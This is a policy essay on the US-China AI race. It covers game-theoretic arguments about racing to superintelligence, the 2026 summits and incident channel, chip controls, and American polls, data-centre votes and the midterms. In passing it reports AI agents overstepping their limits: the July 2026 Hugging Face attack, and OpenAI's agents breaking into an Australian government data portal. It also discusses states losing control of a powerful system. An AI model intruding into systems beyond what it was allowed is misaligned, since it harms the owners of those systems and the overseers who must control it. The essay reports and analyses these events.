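The American fear of losing to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials the same year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a data scandal in 2018, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones.

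Companies have since used the same argument to ask for very different things:

| Company | What it wanted | What it said about China |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI, military contractors | More Pentagon spending on AI | Either America or its adversaries will own AI; China spends three times as much |
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip exports | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
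| Nvidia, the chipmaker | Looser limits on chip exports | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | No safety-testing law in California | The law would let China take the lead |
| OpenAI | Data centres, government customers, freer use of copyrighted work | Each proposal would help to beat China |

Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions about chips from the same rivalry, and each conclusion suited its company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Their self-interest is a reason to distrust their advice, but it doesn't show that they invented the threat or that officials believed in it only because of them.

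Officials also heard this from people with less to gain commercially. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. President Biden's government restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Some of the officials behind that decision had worked at research centres concerned with catastrophic risk, and they feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent lead. Transformer's author co-wrote the study the article draws on. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also supported some of the research centres that influenced Biden's policy, which the article discloses.

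### What each government means by winning

Biden's advisers thought winning meant reaching AGI first, so they tried to slow China down by denying it chips. Trump's first AI adviser, David Sacks, thought it meant getting the world to run on American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips abroad. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction". Trump sounds closer to Biden's advisers. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him telling reporters on 20 November, "But whoever wins SI wins." However, his administration uses "SI", for super intelligence, as its name for all AI, so it is hard to tell whether he expects a single decisive prize.

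The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI plan, aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's main planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries used profitably without inventing them. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to reach AGI would probably require.

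The rivalry is still real. The head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investments (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). In its latest Five-Year Plan, China says it will explore ways to develop general AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). American generals could reasonably worry about that even if no Chinese leader believes in superintelligence.

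China's official goals may also be modest because it cannot buy enough advanced chips. The shortage gives it good reason to concentrate on using AI cheaply, and it might become more ambitious if it could make its own chips.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that the two countries were not yet racing to AGI, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers between countries. For China, it relies on work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article, so the paper and the article are not independent sources.

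### The case that the race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the assumptions of those who advocate a race to superintelligence are true, even the winner should not want a race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

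A decisive advantage would have to cancel a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories first. It might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader could try to hide the project, but its scale would make that difficult. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spend time on safety. If the rival could steal the work by spying, the leader would lose its lead, and a rival that couldn't steal it would have more reason to attack.

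The second danger is that the state loses control of the system. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of, but they don't estimate how likely that is. One country could gain such a lead only if progress were too fast for rivals to keep up, which would also leave little time to develop safeguards. The third danger is that the few people who controlled the system could overpower their own government and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

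They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. By the same calculation as in the earlier example, a state does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above one ninth, so the two states would need very little trust to avoid racing.

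The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on the large gap between 10 and 2. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing makes sense. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction would go ahead. It would hold back only if the dangers of war and of tyranny at home added a good deal to the 10 per cent.

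Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a payoff table, but it supports their conclusion less well than they suggest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that a lead would be decisive. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. But a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is the better choice if the state has even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back.

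Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. They argue that the United States could instead influence China through agreements, inspections and threats. If it can, the table is misleading because it shows the rival's choice as fixed.

Roussel and colleagues ask how much a government would have to fear disaster before it preferred to pause. Their paper has not been through peer review, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −C to both sides. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15 per cent chance of disaster. If little luck is involved, their formulas give these results:

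| Cost of disaster (C) | Equal rivals | One rival well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

"Well ahead" here means that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. When C is 3, the laggard finds this worth the risk, as American opponents of a pause fear, but when C is 5 it does not. Equal rivals can agree to pause once C passes about 1.6. If losing is less bad, so that a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, that threshold falls to about 0.8.

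The model supports a moratorium less than the paper's title suggests. A state that pauses in the model can still win, so "pausing" means building superintelligence with the greatest care, whereas a real ban would deny both sides the prize. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments have become more worried, citing Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term.

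### Where a sceptical government would object

An official who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon would have no reason to race towards it, but would still have other reasons to compete. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and they don't argue against seeking one. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to Sacks's goal of getting the world to use American technology.

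Another official might accept that superintelligence is possible but trust the companies to control it. Many AI researchers are less confident. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are opinions about systems that don't exist yet. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence that companies can lose track of the systems they already have, although OpenAI stopped its agents.

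The official could also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so a slower race would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. They also point out that a test showing that a model is dangerous is of little use to a country that feels unable to stop. Better control of the models would not solve every problem, since somebody could deliberately misuse a system that followed its instructions exactly.

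The claim that a lead would provoke an attack has the least evidence. Losing teams in the game *Intelligence Rising* often attacked, but real leaders would have to fear nuclear retaliation. When the United States alone had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union built its own instead of attacking. China has so far responded to the chip controls by trying to make better chips. But neither country believed it was weeks away from permanent defeat, and a government that did might take risks that now look absurd. It might also begin with a cyberattack, which would be less likely to start a war.

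In 2025 Schmidt, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, proposed using this threat deliberately. Each country would be ready to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, so nobody would attempt one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this could last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country do without the huge data centres its rivals could target. If companies learned to stop cyberattacks, rivals could sabotage a project only with missiles. The plan also works only if each government already believes the other would carry out the threat.

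Verification may be the hardest of these problems. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because satellites can detect large data centres, and because states that need so little trust can accept imperfect checks. They draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions.

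A verifiable limit on AI research was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. The leading companies use the models they sell to help build the next ones, so research and ordinary business can share the same chips. A satellite can count data centres but can't see what is running inside them. Inspectors would need access to the companies' records, and each government would worry that the inspectors were stealing secrets. AI laboratories are therefore hard to monitor, more like the biological laboratories of the 1970s than the radars that the 1972 missile defence treaty restricted.

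### The summits of 2026

In the spring of 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. He soon led the American side in talks with China. At the Beijing summit in May, the two governments agreed to begin discussing AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials argued that the talks would show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable. People who want to win the race could support the talks for that reason alone.

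Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York in September, where they proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi approved it in Washington later that week. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

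The incident channel is sensible because, if AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* recalls that OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal, which makes the risk easy to imagine. But a warning helps only if the other side believes it, and a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. By 17 November, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

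Bessent described the dialogue on 10 November as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI.

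VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions that agreement. China's state news agency reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

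The new promise probably restricts both armies very little. An officer could satisfy the wording by approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds, and Liao warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on such recommendations. The Pentagon had announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and nothing Bessent said would prevent it. The governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網.

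Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies promised on 3 December to hire outside auditors and set up internal monitoring teams by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. These measures might prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but they don't limit how fast the companies may develop AI, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

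### Chips and Chinese distrust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they wanted to develop their own chips.

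The chip rules make it harder for American officials to persuade China that they want anything except to stay ahead. Some Chinese specialists who favour safety rules also struggle to make their case at home. The American researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after Trump's government had published a plan that began by announcing a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

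Beijing dismissed the American companies' calls to slow down in the autumn of 2026, and Chinese officials had reason to see them as containment. Dario Amodei, who made the best-known call, had supported chip controls for years. In a 2024 essay, he called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He may sincerely fear the technology, but an agreement to halt development at that point would also have preserved the American lead.

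China has made a similar objection to nuclear disarmament, refusing to join talks with the United States and Russia and saying that its arsenal is much smaller (La Opinión, *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20*, 2026). Kosygin likewise objected in 1967 to limits that would have left the Americans ahead in missiles. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, too, a laggard needs to fear disaster much more than a leader does before it will pause. China would probably want something in return for slowing down, such as access to chips or research, which is roughly the bargain Stafford and Trager propose. Bessent's offer to exchange testing methods is a very small step toward such a bargain.

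### Managing accidents without slowing down

Trump has become somewhat more willing to admit that AI is dangerous. In September he wrote that the government "will rein things in if we have to", according to The Independent News' *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (2026). In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements". After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also promised to oppose any international regulation that would stifle AI.

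Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States "must stay ahead" because its laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The American government still wants to win, but now also wants to avoid an unintended war. In Nye's terms, this is simple learning. There is even less evidence that China has changed its aim, as it is still spreading AI through its economy and developing its own chips.

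Neither government has made a sacrifice that would be hard to explain unless its aim had changed. A hotline requires almost no sacrifice, and a country determined to win needs one as much as a country that isn't. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 and kept building missiles for more than twenty years. That hotline was still worth having, and a reliable AI channel would be too.

Some of the people who promoted the race have changed their position more than the government has. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. By November 2026 Wang was Meta's chief AI officer, and he wrote in an essay that it was "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they were. He called for researchers to depart from the default path, though he may still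 want America to lead.

The talks may also depend on American confidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that Trump felt free to approve them because he believed the United States was ahead. If Chinese models caught up, he might see less reason to continue. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. The announced topics include new technologies, deregulation and energy security, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026).

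## Public opinion and the AI race

The American government still wants to win the AI race, but in several polls in the autumn of 2026 most Americans said that AI is developing too fast. On 3 November, voters in about forty communities approved restrictions on data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies need to train and run their models. So far this opposition has limited where companies can build data centres more than how fast they develop AI.

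### What Americans told pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was developing too quickly.

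CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, a few days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China.

One person can hold both views, by wanting both countries to slow down but fearing what would happen if only America did. In the payoff example, that person is in a stag hunt. American support for the nuclear freeze in the 1980s similarly depended on the Soviet Union freezing too. To learn how firmly people want a slower pace, a pollster would have to ask whether they would still want it if China went ahead.

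The Associated Press and NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People could rate every aim as important, so they did not have to choose between safety and leading the AI race. CBS News's question about China directly raised the rivalry, which may be why people gave a more competitive answer.

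ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos published a third poll, of more than 2,500 people, on 21 October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, although respondents were almost evenly divided on whether it was good for them personally. About two-thirds opposed building new data centres in the country. Asked about particular dangers, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent that it would cause human extinction. Fewer than a third saw a high chance that AI would give the United States a technological advantage over other countries, according to *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Many Americans may therefore want their country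 to stay ahead of China without expecting it to gain much by winning.

Answers about extinction depend heavily on the choices that pollsters offer. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would wipe out humanity, nearly twice ABC's 33 per cent. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports that this included 20 per cent who saw a "significant risk" and 17 per cent who thought extinction "almost certain". Those two groups add up to 37 per cent, close to ABC's figure, so most of the gap comes from people who chose "moderate risk". It is hard to believe that one American in six really expects AI to kill everyone, given how few named AI as their main reason for voting a few weeks later, so some were probably expressing strong dislike.

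### Earlier polls and other countries

Many Americans were already uneasy about AI before the incidents of 2026, though the incidents may have given them a more definite fear. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Most of the rise came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, long before the attack on Hugging Face.

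People elsewhere tend to be less worried about AI than Americans. When Pew asked the same question in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, and among the European countries only Italy and Greece were about as worried as the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because online surveys there reach mostly educated city dwellers, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Neither question was about the pace of AI, but the 44-point gap suggests that Xi faces much less public pressure to slow down than Trump does.

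### Votes on data centres

Americans who think AI is moving too fast can't vote on when Anthropic trains its next model, but some may be able to vote on data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured tighter limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The only measure on which voters didn't favour tighter limits was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Nearly half of the restrictions were in Ohio.

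The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six communities that voted to ban data centres. These were local votes, and no state voted for a ban, despite the claim in the article's headline that all ten did. Many of the other measures apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts of power, or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A 25-megawatt cap does keep out the largest AI sites, which can use hundreds of megawatts, but a company that loses one site can look for another in a town that wants the tax revenue.

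Limits on building data centres may even help the companies that are already ahead. As National Law Review points out, finished data centres become more valuable when new ones are harder to build. A newcomer would then have to pay more for computing power, while a company with its own data centres could keep using them.

Most people who object to data centres do not seem to be thinking about the AI race. In August 2026, survey researchers found that 65 per cent of 1,000 Americans opposed data centres in their communities. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment as a reason, 15 per cent mentioned noise and other effects on daily life, and 10 per cent mentioned utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.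 Many of the other opponents might accept a quieter data centre with its own power supply.

But dislike of AI probably adds to these complaints. In exit polls, voters who thought AI did more harm than good were also the ones who opposed a local data centre. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told focus groups that data centres support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Some participants replied that those services already seemed to be working fine.

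### AI in the midterm elections

Trump strongly supported data centres during the campaign, but many Republican candidates distanced themselves from him on the issue. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted an immediate moratorium. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" in an advertisement and beat him by about 50 per cent to 45, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The elections brought Democrats to power in Congress.

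How much AI appears to have contributed to this depends on the question voters were asked. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Yet when Buchanan's firm asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1 per cent. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists the main concerns in CNN's exit poll as the economy (39 per cent), democracy (32), immigration (14), health care (8), foreign policy (4) and crime (3). These add up to 100, so CNN probably did not offer AI as an answer. The results are compatible, because an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being their main concern.

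The August survey gives some evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with Democratic voting after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who disliked Trump for other reasons may have turned against data centres because he supported them. Most people who voted Republican also opposed having a data centre nearby. Drawing on exit polls, CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, with voters unhappy about prices, tariffs and the war with Iran. The issue therefore seems more likely to have had a small effect on the result than a decisive one.

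Campaign groups claimed much more. Climate Power said a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, Democrats led by only 23 to 21 per cent on which party people trusted more to handle AI, and 39 per cent trusted neither. The questions differ, so Climate Power's figure could be correct, but it doesn't show that voters prefer Democratic policy on AI in general. Another group, Data Center Resistance, said technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). If true, that makes the result more impressive, but the estimate comes from one side of the campaign.

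The election record of the AI industry's political groups is weak evidence of public opinion. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and whose backers include investors and an executive from OpenAI, supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic, supported 17, and ten won. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which reports these figures, explains that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Only 5 per cent of direct spending by such groups went to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". His group had spent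 $15 million on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law but lost a Democratic primary in June.

### From votes to laws

Voters can change federal policy only through politicians, and Trump has shown little sign of listening. In September, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. He said during the campaign that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre, and days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that built them abroad. He cannot run for president again, so he has less to lose from an unpopular policy than members of Congress do. The experiment with Israeli legislators suggests that politicians respond to public opinion when they expect to suffer for ignoring it.

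Congress will find it harder to slow AI than it did to stop the supersonic airliner. The airliner depended on public money, so its opponents won as soon as one chamber refused to fund it. Private investors finance AI, so companies can carry on if Congress does nothing. A law to slow them would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Leading the Future therefore needs only enough senators to block a bill, even if the public isn't persuaded that AI is safe.

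The AI bills closest to passing in early December would tighten export controls without slowing American companies. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes three such proposals, which lawmakers were trying to include in a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three. The proposals would mainly hold China back, which fits the public's wish to stay ahead better than its wish for a slower pace. The waiting period that Amodei wants has no comparable bill to carry it yet.

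The new Congress may be more willing to regulate AI. It will include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who helped pass two of the most extensive state AI laws. Democratic committee leaders can also call executives to testify without Trump's approval, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas technology executives would receive (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Hearings could make public the kind of private records that would show why companies slowed down, although they cannot limit a company's training runs.

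### What politicians and companies have done differently

Politicians' positions on AI have changed more than the law has. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he still came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Abbott has also grown more sceptical, although the Democratic adviser who pointed this out admitted he had not seen the governor's private polls. Both men may have changed their minds or merely feared losing. Either way, they were talking mostly about data centres and state rules, and they could support restrictions in those areas while still wanting America to win the AI race.

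Companies and their backers have become more careful about politics. After Bores lost, Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, but the pressure came from OpenAI's employees, who are a small and unusual part of the public. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's political groups changed their tactics because voters in both parties were hostile.

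There is much less evidence that public opinion slowed the development of models. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed security failures, and Anthropic said it delayed training to improve its safety and security. Both companies may have expected public anger to lead to harsher laws, but nothing they have published shows that this expectation determined the timing. The election seems to have made their calls for legislation more realistic. When Amodei and Altman set out their proposals on 30 November, they were addressing a Congress in which many members had just won office by criticising the AI industry.
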